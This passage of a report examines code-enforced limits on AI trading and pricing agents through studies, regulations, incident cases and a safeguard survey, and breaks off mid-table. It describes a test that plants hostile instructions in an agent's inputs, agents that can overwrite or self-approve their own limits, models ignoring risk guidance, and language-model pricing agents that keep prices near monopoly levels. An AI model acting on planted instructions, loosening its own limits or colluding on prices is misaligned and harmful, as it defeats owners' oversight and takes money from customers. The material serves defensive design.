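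*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same lesson from Prediction Arena. It reports that Prediction Arena's models often ignored risk guidance in their prompts, while the cap of 15% per market and the solvency check held. The paper's own system, Raven-Agent, also trades on prediction markets and checks five limits in code: the size of each trade, total exposure, the amount at risk on each event, the loss on each position and the account's drawdown. Unlike Prediction Arena's cap, the event limit adds up all bets on the same event. Bets on the weather in different cities would still count separately.

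Raven-Agent was tested by replaying one set of recorded forecasts with different trading rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked. Adding Raven-Agent's filters and limits reduced the loss to 4.7%, and replacing the fixed stake with its formula for bet size turned it into a gain of 15.9%. That gain is $131 on 42 trades, so a few lucky bets could account for it. The replay held every position to the end, so it did not test the limit on losses per position.

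### Fixed rules in an investing system

*Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (Feng, Lau and colleagues, 2026) presents Steward, a system that puts code between the model's decision and the broker at every step. Four of its nine language-model agents read news, company filings, economic data and prices, and another, the Portfolio Manager, turns their reports into a list of target positions.

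For each position, the Portfolio Manager states what share of the account it should make up, from 0 to 20%, and what would prove the idea wrong. The 20% limit is part of the required output format, so the software discards a target of 45% before any other code sees it. The model never writes an order. Fixed code calculates the number of shares and a stop price, at which the broker will sell the position. The size is the smaller of two amounts:

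position value = min(target weight × account value, 0.5% of account value × price / (price − stop))

The second amount limits the loss from a sale at the stop price to 0.5% of the account. Suppose the account is worth $100,000 and the model's target is the full 20% in a stock priced at $50. If neither the Portfolio Manager nor the analyst who studies prices has set a stop, the code places it two average daily ranges below the entry price. With an average range of $1.50, the stop is at $47. The target alone would allow 400 shares, but at a loss of $3 a share, the $500 loss limit allows only 166, worth $8,300. For a full 20% target, the 0.5% limit is the tighter of the two whenever the stop is more than 2.5% below the entry price.

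The stop price is not guaranteed. If bad news arrives overnight and the stock opens at $35, the 166 shares lose $2,490, five times the intended maximum. With 400 shares, the loss would be $6,000.

Rules in code then check the orders. They reject any purchase that would make cash negative, take one position above 20% of the account, take one industry sector above 40%, or raise net exposure above 90%. They also reject purchases without a stop and all purchases after a 3% loss in one day. Only a plan that passes these checks goes to a second language model, the Risk Manager, which can reject it or change its orders but cannot approve anything the rules have blocked. If the Risk Manager does not give a valid answer, the system rejects the plan.

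This sequence matters because the system can rewrite some of its own prompts. Once a quarter, a language model reviews the results and proposes up to three additions or deletions. Each proposal must target one of six agents on a fixed list. The list excludes the Risk Manager and the Position Reviewer, which decides when to sell, and the limits are in code that no proposal can target. *AllPath* similarly lets its agent tighten a stop in its own strategy, but doesn't let it give itself permission to trade without approval.

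Steward went through two of these reviews. The code blocked the first proposal because it was 282 characters long and the maximum was 200. It accepted the second, which concerned how to report missed opportunities. Neither proposal was an attempt to weaken a limit, so the belief that self-edits cannot change the rules rests on the design of the code, with little added support from these two reviews.

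### Steward's results

Steward traded for 102 days, from 8 April to 10 September 2026, in a paper account with $100,000 and live prices. It gained 5.0%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 12.4%. Its returns were less volatile than the fund's, but its largest drawdown was deeper (6.0% compared with 4.5%). On average, it invested only 56% of its money. Feng and colleagues attribute this partly to the hard rules, which reduced some purchases, and partly to the 180 of 492 orders that expired or were cancelled, so the effect of the rules alone is unknown. In TradeGauntlet's more controlled test, the aggregate gate reduced Claude Sonnet's two-sided trades by about 15%.

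Steward's most impressive result came between 22 June and 29 July, when it lost 0.3% while a fund of semiconductor companies fell by 24.6%. But its agents had already sold their semiconductor shares in May. Feng and colleagues also applied the fixed rules to a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently performed well, and it lost 27% in the same period. Steward's small loss therefore owes much to its agents' judgement or luck.

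Their backtest from 2015 to 2026 is better evidence about the rules, because it involves no language model. It compares the same weekly purchases with and without them:

| Purchases | Yearly return without rules | Yearly return with rules | Largest drawdown without rules | Largest drawdown with rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random stocks (median of 50 runs) | 17% | 14% | 37% | 28% |
| Recent winners | 61% | 41% | 61% | 33% |

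The rules reduced the largest drawdown in all 50 random runs, but they also lowered returns somewhat. The returns are unrealistically high because the test used companies from a list drawn up in 2026, which favours those that had done well. This bias affects both versions, so comparing them is still useful. Part of the improvement comes simply from keeping at least 10% in cash.

For the recent winners, most of the protection came from a rule that sells everything after a loss of 3% in one day. Without it, the largest drawdown was 60%, almost as bad as with no rules. The rule never triggered a sale during the live trial. It works for one account, but if hundreds of agents used it in the same thinly traded stock, their sales could trigger one another, as the stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

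Feng and colleagues also inserted hostile text into recorded inputs, such as an instruction to put 45% of the account into one stock. The Portfolio Manager did not follow the text in any of 30 attempts. The hard limits were never needed, but they would have blocked the 45% and 60% positions that two of the texts called for. They would have allowed an instruction to put 15% of the account into a bad stock, which only the models could have stopped.

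### What US and EU rules require

The US market access rule, 15c3-5, and the EU's RTS 6 both require checks before an order reaches the market:

| Check | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Reject unreasonable prices | Price limits for each instrument |
| Size | Reject unreasonable sizes | Maximum value and maximum volume |
| Repetition | Reject apparent duplicates | Maximum number of messages |
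| Total exposure | Credit limit for each customer, capital limit for the broker's own trading | Market and credit risk limits based on the firm's capital |
| Instruments | Block restricted securities | Block instruments the trader has no permission to trade |

Neither the US rule nor RTS 6 sets numerical limits. The US rule leaves them to the broker's judgement, but the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says a broker should be prepared to show why it chose a particular credit limit. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their risk limits as prices and the supply of orders change, and to include every order in the calculation as soon as they send it. Neither rule lists a daily loss limit among the required checks.

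Brokers have to check orders before they reach the market. The SEC's staff reject "chase and cancel", in which the broker lets a bad order into the market and immediately tries to cancel it, because the order might trade before the cancellation arrives. They also confirm that the rule covers computer-generated orders, which would include an AI agent's, but does not cover ordinary futures.

Both sets of rules are strict about who controls the limits. In the United States, the broker with access to the exchange must control them. The broker may buy its software from another company, but that company must be independent of the customer, and only the broker can change the settings. The SEC reasoned that a customer in charge of the checks "would be policing itself". The one exception is that customers that are brokers themselves can take over some of the checks on legal compliance if they know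 the final customer better, but they can never take over the financial limits.

RTS 6 makes a trading firm responsible for the limits on its own algorithms. When a firm gives clients direct electronic access to a market, their orders must also pass through its controls, and the European Commission requires that only the firm can set or change those limits. In both systems, a check that a customer builds into an agent can therefore add to the broker's controls but cannot replace them.

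Hard limits bind the agent, but staff can relax them. After a credit limit blocks an order, a US broker can raise the limit if the broker records the reason. In exceptional circumstances, RTS 6 lets a firm submit a blocked order for one specific trade after the risk department verifies it and a designated person approves it. An agent should not be able to start either process on its own, because it would then be requesting exceptions to its own limits.

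These rules mainly protect brokers and markets. The US credit limit is meant to cap the broker's exposure, and a customer who pays in cash creates little exposure, so an agent can lose the whole deposit without breaking the rule. According to the SEC's staff, a broker has to count an order against the limit only when it sends the order to an exchange or a similar trading system. Orders that go to a wholesale dealer, as retail orders often do, don't have to count. Account holders who want a limit on position size or daily losses may have to set it themselves, in code that their agent cannot edit.

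## How hard limits fail

A firm can write a sensible limit and still send an order that the limit should have stopped. In the documented cases, the limit failed because it was not connected to the orders, a trader clicked past it, it was set at the wrong amount, it existed only in a description of the system, or it measured something other than the possible loss. The two most costly cases involved conventional software and a typing mistake, but they still matter for AI agents, whose orders pass through the same kinds of checks.

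### Knight Capital's unconnected limits

Knight Capital ran most of its order checks before a customer's order reached its router, a program that split the order into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how, on 1 August 2012, the router itself began to create orders that no customer had asked for. Those orders did not pass through the earlier checks.

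The fault began with an old function in the router that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function counted the shares traded for each customer order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the function. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but not the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, the old function started without a working counter.

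Knight Capital's trading system kept sending orders to the market for each of 212 small customer orders. In 45 minutes, Knight traded 397 million shares, an average of almost 1.9 million for each customer order. The firm ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and short positions worth $3.15 billion in 74 others.

Knight had several safeguards that might have helped:

| Safeguard | Why it did not stop the orders |
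| --- | --- |
| $2 million position limit on the account that collected the unexplained trades | No link to any system that could block orders |
| Screen showing the firm's positions | No alerts, no display of the limits, and delays when trading was heavy |
| Limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | Did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, including all 212 |
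| Position limits for some trading groups | Ignored orders still waiting to trade |
| 97 automatic emails that named the error before the market opened | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, a $2 million limit that could block orders would have stopped the router almost at once. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups already had one that automatically shut down some strategies if they lost too much.

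The router did not have one, so staff searched for the fault while the orders kept going out. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on the old function there too. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and that a second technician could have prevented the event by checking the installation. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

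### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. The order form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the second. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the software created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

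Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), later fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains why the trader did not see the mistake. The form had a field that normally showed the basket's value, but its price feed was down. The software replaced the missing price with −1 and multiplied it by 58 million. The trader saw −58,000,000, which looked like a sale of $58 million, and clicked "Execute".

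A window then listed 711 warnings, and only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which cancelled an order whatever the trader did. Most were soft blocks, and the trader overrode them all at once without reading the full list. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its message didn't show the basket's value because of the missing price data. A final window showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

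| Stage | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Basket as entered | $444 billion |
| Left after the hard blocks | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | $189 billion |
| Suspended by the algorithm's own controls | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks failed to stop the rest of the basket because they checked each stock separately. The limit was $2 billion per order, and the average order in the basket was about $1.3 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard limit on the whole basket since 2013, but the London desk had none. The FCA found that a basket limit in London would have prevented the incident. A hard limit based on each stock's daily trading volume would also have cancelled every order, but Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed the algorithm.

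The algorithm spread its sales over the day, which gave the trader time to notice a strange position after about ten minutes and cancel the remaining orders a few minutes later. Meanwhile, an index of European shares had fallen by 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The team covering for the absent monitoring staff had 284 alerts about the basket on its own screens, but it had called other desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling.

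The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds that the firm had tested its systems one at a time, but not how an order passed through several of them. Such a test could have revealed the gaps. In another part of the business, traders had changed a setting for the maximum order value 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

Replacing the trader with a language model would not make the override safe. A model might read all 711 warnings and still dismiss them if it had already accepted a false headline. A soft block adds protection only when someone else has to approve the order.

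### A tip of 52 million tokens

On 22 February 2026, an AI trading agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip but sent its entire holding of that token. The agent put the value at about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had built the agent days earlier, told it to make no mistakes and given it $50,000.

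The tokens were separate from the $50,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that strangers had created a token named after the agent and given the agent 5% of the supply. A software crash then wiped the agent's record of its recent conversation, including the fact that it owned these tokens.

In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, Pash (writing as pashpashpash) describes what happened next. A user asked for about $320, and the agent bought roughly $300 of the token to give away. It checked its balance only after the purchase, saw 52 million tokens, mistook them all for the new purchase and sent them. The balance was correct, but the agent needed the difference between the balances before and after the purchase to know how many tokens it had just bought.

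Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* gives a different explanation, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but sent about a thousand times as many. At the reported values, 52,439 tokens were worth between $250 and $450, which also fits the size of the tip. Pash's explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the agent sending everything it had. A unit error would have matched the whole balance only by coincidence.

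A dollar cap on each transfer would have caught either mistake. A cap on the number of tokens would be less reliable, because a new token's price can change tenfold in a day. The gate also needs a way to value the tokens. Estimates of this transfer ranged from $250,000 to $450,000, but the recipient got only about $40,000 because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. The market price is a better basis for a safety limit than the likely sale proceeds because it gives the higher figure.

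An order gate that checks only trades would have missed this mistake, because the agent transferred the tokens instead of trading them. An agent needs either a separate limit on transfers or, as in Prediction Arena, no ability to make them.

Retail customers cannot count on recovering money that an agent loses in unwanted trades. Finder reviewed the disclosures of five platforms that offer trading agents and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The US scheme that protects customers when a broker fails does not cover unwanted trades at a solvent broker. Coinbase does let customers limit how much capital an agent can use and the size of its trades.

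### Limits that exist only on paper

A developer who copies the code of a published design may not get all the safeguards in its description. Wang and Saxena studied 15 academic designs and checked the code of the seven that had released it. None of the seven enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the language model. Four lacked a component that their paper or documentation described, such as the risk agent in a system called QuantAgent.

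They also rated each of the seven designs twice, once from the paper and once from the code. The two ratings agreed in only 39 of 63 cases. In the others, the code was sometimes rated better than its description and sometimes worse.

These releases are research prototypes, and none contains code that sends orders to a broker, so a missing position limit does no harm until someone connects the software to an account. That has become much easier now that brokers run agent servers. Whoever connects it also has to add the limit, and might not realise this if the design's diagram shows a risk manager.

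Two of the seven also run code written by the model directly on the host computer, without isolating it. If the developer stores a position limit in a file on that computer, the model's code might be able to change it, so it is not a hard limit. The limits in OpenProphet, an open-source options agent, are not hard limits either. Wang and Saxena found that it keeps them in code, but all in one object that the agent can overwrite with a single call.

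### A missing option that multiplies the loss

A limit on the size of options orders can fail to prevent large losses even when it receives correct data and applies to every order, because the size of an options order is a poor guide to how much the trader can lose on it.

A put is an option to sell shares, here 100, at a fixed price called the strike until an expiry date. Suppose an agent expects a stock to stay above $100. It sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95, a combination called a bull put spread. After paying for the second put, it keeps $1 a share, or $100 in total.

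If the stock falls to $80, the agent has to buy 100 shares at $100 each, but the put it owns lets it sell them at $95. It loses $5 a share, less the $1 a share it received, for a total loss of $400. A deeper fall does not increase the loss.

Without the $95 put, the agent has to buy at $100 and has no guaranteed price at which to sell. If the shares become worthless, it loses $99 a share, or $9,900. (This keeps the premium at $1 to make the comparison simple. A single put would bring in somewhat more, so the loss would be slightly smaller.)

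| Share price at expiry | Spread | Single put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $50 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

The results are the same until the stock falls below $95, so a backtest or live trial in which the stock never fell that far would not reveal the danger. The single put would probably look better in such a test, because the agent saves the cost of the protection.

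Most of the limits in the previous section would not catch the change either. The agent is still betting that the stock will not fall, and it still sells one contract. The total number of contracts drops from two to one, so a limit on order size becomes easier to pass.

The same mistake with calls, which are options to buy shares, can cost even more, because a call sold without shares or another call to cover it has no maximum loss. Human traders have made this kind of bet too. After the price of natural gas jumped by 18% in 2018, a fund that had sold uncovered gas options told about 290 clients that their money was gone.

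The agent may end up without the protective option because it decides the option costs too much, its order doesn't fill, or it sells the option too early. An attacker who can influence what the agent reads might persuade it that the option costs too much without publishing anything false, since such options usually do expire worthless. A filter that looks for forged news or planted instructions would then find nothing to remove.

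### Safeguards in 26 options agents

In October 2026, Wang and Saxena published a survey of the safeguards that options agents have. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects, which a keyword filter and a reading of the remaining descriptions narrowed to 215 options agents or tools for them. Most are very new, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around a single programming contest.

The team scored 26 systems in detail: all eight broker interfaces they found for agents, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine smaller projects chosen for their variety. They looked for 18 safeguards in each system's public documents and code. A safeguard earned full credit only if code, configuration or the platform's policy enforced it outside the model. It earned partial credit if it depended on the prompt, if it was optional, or if the agent could bypass it. The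 team also calculated the largest loss that the documented features would allow.

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without a person approving each order | Can reach unlimited loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, fewer stars | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
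| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Pre-trade limits are probably less common than the total of 10 out of 22 suggests, because six of the ten are in the group that the team selected by hand for variety. Among the broker interfaces and the more popular open-source projects, only 4 of 15 have such a limit.

The definition is also broad, because a system gets full credit if a person must approve every order. One of the main points of Wang and Saxena's survey is that 4 of the 13 systems with unlimited loss enforce a cap on order size. But three of those four are the systems that require a person's approval, so they may have no size cap.

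Customer approval is weak protection when a spread is missing its protective option, because the customer sees what looks like an ordinary order that brings in a premium. The interfaces from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation both require approval, but both still allow unlimited losses if the customer's account permits uncovered options.

Some of the broker interfaces repeat older failures. Webull's software contains limits on order value and quantity, but the code that checks options orders never uses them, much as Knight's $2 million limit was not connected to its router. On tastytrade's interface, an order needs a token from a trial run, but the agent can request the token and approve its own order, just as the Citigroup trader could clear the warning on their own trade.

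None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of the text it reads or checks its market data against an independent feed. The size limits therefore have to work even when the agent has false information. Only four systems calculate the maximum loss and enforce a limit on it before placing an order, and none of those four can lose an unlimited amount.

Two of the four, the interfaces from Robinhood and the broker Alpaca, rely on a ban on uncovered options. The ban rules out unlimited losses but does not necessarily prevent the $9,900 loss in the example. Both brokers let customers sell a put if they set aside enough cash to buy the shares, so an agent with $10,000 in cash could still lose its protective option and keep the riskier position.

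The survey describes what these systems would allow, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of an autonomous options agent losing money. One person and a language model did the scoring, and no second person checked it, so some individual scores may be wrong. The survey does not cover private trading firms. The finding about inputs is harder to dispute because it holds for every system surveyed, though a broker could have undocumented checks.

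### Remedies and what they cost

Each of these failures has a fairly direct remedy, but most of the remedies also block some legitimate orders:

| Failure | Remedy | What it may block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limit not connected to orders | Check orders after the last program that can create them | Valid orders, if the records are out of date |
| Trader or agent can override it | Hard limit on the whole basket, with exceptions only from someone else | Large orders that are genuine |
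| Wrong amount or unit | Cap in dollars, using a price from outside the model | Urgent trades when the price feed is down |
| Exists only on paper | Send forbidden orders to a test account and confirm that the gate rejects them | Nothing, but it takes time |
| Measures the wrong quantity | Calculate the largest possible loss before each order | Some common options strategies |

For a router like Knight's, the final check can be a simple sum. If a customer ordered P shares, x have already traded and w are in waiting orders, a new order for q shares should pass only if

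x + w + q ≤ P

Once a 500-share order is complete, x equals P, and the gate rejects everything else the router sends for it.

Citigroup added a hard limit of $4 billion on the whole basket within two weeks and cut the limit for each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit would have stopped the $444 billion mistake. But it is 69 times the value the trader intended, so it would still allow a basket 60 times too large. A large bank sometimes has genuine orders of that size, but an agent with a small account does not, so its limit can be as low as a few times its usual order.

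The largest possible loss on options is easier to calculate than it sounds. On a graph of profit against the final share price, a position whose options all expire on the same day forms straight lines that bend only at the strikes. Its worst result must therefore be at a price of zero or at one of the strikes, unless the loss keeps growing as the price rises. The gate can rule that out by checking that every call sold has a purchased call or 100 shares to cover it. The largest loss is then

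−min[P(0), P(K₁), …, P(Kₙ)]

where P(S) is the profit if the share price ends at S, and K₁ to Kₙ are the strikes. For the spread, the three results are −$400 at zero, −$400 at $95 and +$100 at $100, so the largest loss is $400. For the single put, they are −$9,900 at zero and +$100 at $100. A gate with a $1,000 limit would accept the first and reject the second.

The largest-loss calculation has to cover the whole position. A gate that checks only the new order would reject a call sold against shares that the account already owns and that cover it. It could also accept a closing order that increases the possible loss. The trading agent in *AllPath* exempts closing orders from its value limits, which is reasonable for most positions, but selling the $95 put out of the spread raises the largest loss from $400 to $9,900. A better rule is to accept an order if the new largest loss is within the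 limit or no higher than before.

A spread also needs protection while it is being traded, because only one of its two parts may fill if the agent sends them as separate orders. One small project in the survey avoids this by sending both parts as a single order. An agent that cannot do so should buy the protective option first.

A $1,000 limit on losses would prevent an agent from selling a put backed by $10,000 in cash, because the trade could lose more than $1,000. Many investors make this trade deliberately, so the account holder would have to decide whether the strategy is worth the larger possible loss.

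Rejecting orders when the price is missing can be expensive too. On the day of Citigroup's mistake, such a rule would also have blocked the correct $58 million sale. The firm would have remained exposed to that part of the client's trade until the feed returned, and a 1% move against it would have cost $580,000. That is far less than the $48 million it lost, but the firm would face that risk during every outage, and most outages do not coincide with a typing error.

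A firm can end up worse off when only one half of a paired trade goes through than when neither does. In May 2018, Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so that a client could move a holding from another bank. According to the PRA, the exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw only the rejected purchase, split it in two and sent only the first part, for 2 million shares, before the auction closed. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A gate that handles paired trades should link the two orders and accept or reject them together.

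Ordinary limits usually do less dramatic harm, such as the trades that one Claude model lost in TradeGauntlet. Unlike a stop-loss, a limit that only rejects orders does not add any selling.

People also respond to a tight limit by loosening it. One of Citigroup's controls suspended an order if the stock's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing, staff raised the threshold to 15%. The change may have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the basket error, the control suspended only eight orders, and the FCA found that the old threshold would have suspended more. A firm that loosens a limit in a crisis should set a date on which the old value returns automatically, unless someone independent of the traders renews the exception.

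## Safeguards for agents that set prices

No exchange can pause the market when a shop's pricing agent goes wrong. A faulty trading agent mostly loses its owner's money, whereas a pricing agent that charges too much takes money from customers and may look like a success to its owner. People soon notice a price that explodes or collapses, but an alarm that looks for losses or sudden moves won't detect a price that settles 20% above the competitive level and stays there.

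### Two programs and one textbook

*Institutional AI* (2026) points out that repricing software is widespread on the big platforms, so sellers' programs often react mainly to one another. The biologist Michael Eisen described the best-known result in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A colleague of his had tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new ones cost $1,730,045.91. The other cost $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

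The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) describes two booksellers whose programs each set a book's price as a multiple of the other's price. One seller, profnath, charged 99.83% of bordeebook's price, while bordeebook charged about 127% of profnath's. Bordeebook's rule would make sense for a seller that did not have the book and would have to buy the other seller's copy to fill an order.

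Suppose the first seller charges a times the second's price, and the second charges b times the first's. If the first seller's price is p, the second's becomes bp, and the first's next price is abp. After n rounds, the first price is

p × (ab)^n

Prices grow exponentially if ab is above one, shrink towards zero if it is below one, and stay constant if it is one. Here ab is 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268, so prices rose by about 27% a round. Ten rounds would raise the price of bordeebook's copy by a factor of 10.78, from $2.2 million to $23.7 million, the peak it reached on 18 April.

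Neither rule looks dangerous alone, and profnath's always undercuts its rival. A seller can't calculate ab in advance because it doesn't know the other program's multiplier, so it has to limit its own price instead. This table starts profnath's price at $100, assumes one round a day and adds a limit to profnath's program only:

| Limit on profnath's price | After 10 days | After 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
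| None | $1,078 | about $125,000 |
| Rise of at most 5% a day | $163 | $432 |
| The same, but frozen after three such rises until a person approves | $116 | $116 |
| Ceiling of $150 | $150 | $150 |

A price ceiling at one seller stops both sellers' prices from climbing, because bordeebook's price would settle 27% above the ceiling, at $191. The daily cap alone only slows the climb, which gives someone time to notice. It stops the climb if the program also needs approval after several rises in a row.

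In the actual case, someone at profnath did notice. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* reports that profnath cut its price to $106.23 and bordeebook's program followed to $134.97. With the same two rules still running, the price would have returned to its peak in 51 rounds.

### Prices that fall to a penny

A falling loop is more urgent than a rising one, because customers will buy a video game for a penny within minutes but would never pay $23 million for a textbook. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, ab is 0.9801, and a £10 price falls to a penny after 344 rounds. Programs that reprice every minute would reach that price in under six hours.

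On 12 December 2014, a fault in a repricing tool called RepricerExpress cut prices on Amazon's UK site to as little as a penny. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) attributes this to a self-reinforcing loop and puts some sellers' losses at up to $30,000. The fault lasted an hour, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), but one video game retailer had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78. Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the purchases, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014).

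A price floor would have prevented these losses. For an item that costs c to buy and s to ship, on a marketplace that takes a fraction f of the price, the seller breaks even at

floor = (c + s) / (1 − f)

With a cost of £10, shipping of £2 and a fee of 15% of the price, the break-even floor is £14.12. Many repricing tools let sellers set minimum and maximum prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gives RepricerExpress as an example. But a floor set inside the tool may fail if the tool does, so, as with Knight Capital's router, the check belongs after the last program that can change the price.

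Shops have an advantage over stock exchanges because time passes between the sale and the shipment. A second check can hold every order sold below the price floor until a person has looked at it. The floor will also block clearance sales, so someone other than the agent needs to be able to lower it.

### The simulated duopoly

Floors, ceilings and daily caps do little to stop sellers' programs from keeping prices high together. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have made no agreement. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the test market that much of the later work copies. Two sellers, each with a cost of $1 per unit, set prices at the same time, round after round. A lower price attracts some but not all of the rival's customers, and some customers buy nothing.

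If the sellers met only once, each would charge about $1.47, because at that point neither can gain by changing its price alone. This is the competitive price. A single owner of both shops would charge about $1.92, the monopoly price. With 100 potential customers, the model gives these profits per round:

| Prices | Seller A's profit | Seller B's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both charge $1.47 | $22.3 | $22.3 |
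| Both charge $1.92 | $33.8 | $33.8 |
| A cuts to $1.66, B stays at $1.92 | $41.2 | $20.0 |

Starting from the monopoly price, A can gain about $7.40 by cutting its price for one round. If B then lowers its price to $1.47 permanently, A earns about $11.50 less in every later round than it would have without the cut. High prices can therefore last without any agreement if each seller expects the other to punish a cut.

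Calvano and colleagues gave each seller a Q-learning program, the simple kind of reinforcement learning that also appeared in the fund-withdrawal game. It chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous round. As in that game, it kept a running estimate for each choice, but here the estimate also counted future profit:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next round)

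Here α sets the speed of learning and δ, normally 0.95, is the weight on future profit. The result is measured by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of zero means full competition and one means perfect collusion. The programs reached a Δ of 0.7 to 0.9, although they could not communicate and were not told to collude. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a while, and then both gradually returned to their earlier prices.

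The profit gain nearly vanished when the programs had no memory and so could not punish a price cut, and it fell to 16% when δ was 0.35. These results are stronger evidence of collusion than high prices alone, because a badly trained program can overcharge by mistake.

The main doubt was about speed. With typical settings, the programs took 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years at one price change an hour, although prices began to rise much earlier.

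### Language models in the same market

Fish and colleagues removed that doubt by replacing the Q-learning programs with GPT-4 in late 2023. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and could leave notes for its next turn. Within 300 rounds, prices were above the competitive level. One prompt warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and another mentioned that lower prices usually sell more. Neither mentioned collusion, but the first led to clearly higher prices than the second and profits near the monopoly level.

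The team also tested whether an agent's notes affected its prices. They reset finished runs to an early round and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which raised its next price by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by about the same amount.

The result has held in newer models, with some variation. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, and the average price was $1.79. That is 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, but the profit gain was only 43%, probably because some prices overshot the monopoly level or differed between the sellers. Auditors should therefore check both prices and profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) reports a weaker effect with DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the first prompt, 76%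 of runs ended above the competitive price, but under the second, the average price was slightly below it.

### Why a ceiling does not remove collusion

All of these markets already had a kind of price ceiling. The highest price available to the Q-learning programs was about $1.97, just above the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues stated in their prompt that no customer would pay more than the equivalent of about $4.50 on the same scale. Ceilings like these would stop a textbook's price from reaching $23 million, but they don't prevent two sellers from settling at $1.79. A 5% cap on daily price changes would still let the price rise from $1.47 to $1.79 within five days.

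A lower ceiling can still leave sellers with most of the extra profit from collusion. Suppose a regulator sets it at $1.70, halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. If both sellers charge that price, each earns about $30.40, so they keep 71% of the extra profit from perfect collusion. To remove all of it, the ceiling would have to equal the competitive price, but nobody knows that price in a real market, and it changes with costs. A ceiling that lags behind rising costs could force sellers to withdraw the product.

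A public price ceiling may make collusion easier, because sellers who want to keep prices high must first find a price they will all accept, and a published maximum is an obvious candidate. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, simulated sellers could message one another, and one proposed that they all ask for 63, the highest bid. Because 63 was a buyer's bid and not a legal limit, this is only indirect evidence about regulation, but it suggests that sellers should keep their own ceilings private. Blocking messages between rival sellers' agents is another simple hard limit, though it would not have changed Fish and colleagues' results, since their agents could communicate only through prices.

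### Remedies tested so far

Garra tested three remedies on the DeepSeek agents, with seven runs for each prompt. The index is like the profit gain but uses prices, so a value of zero means the competitive price and a value of one means the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Index, first prompt | Index, second prompt | Runs above the competitive price, first prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 | 7 of 7 |
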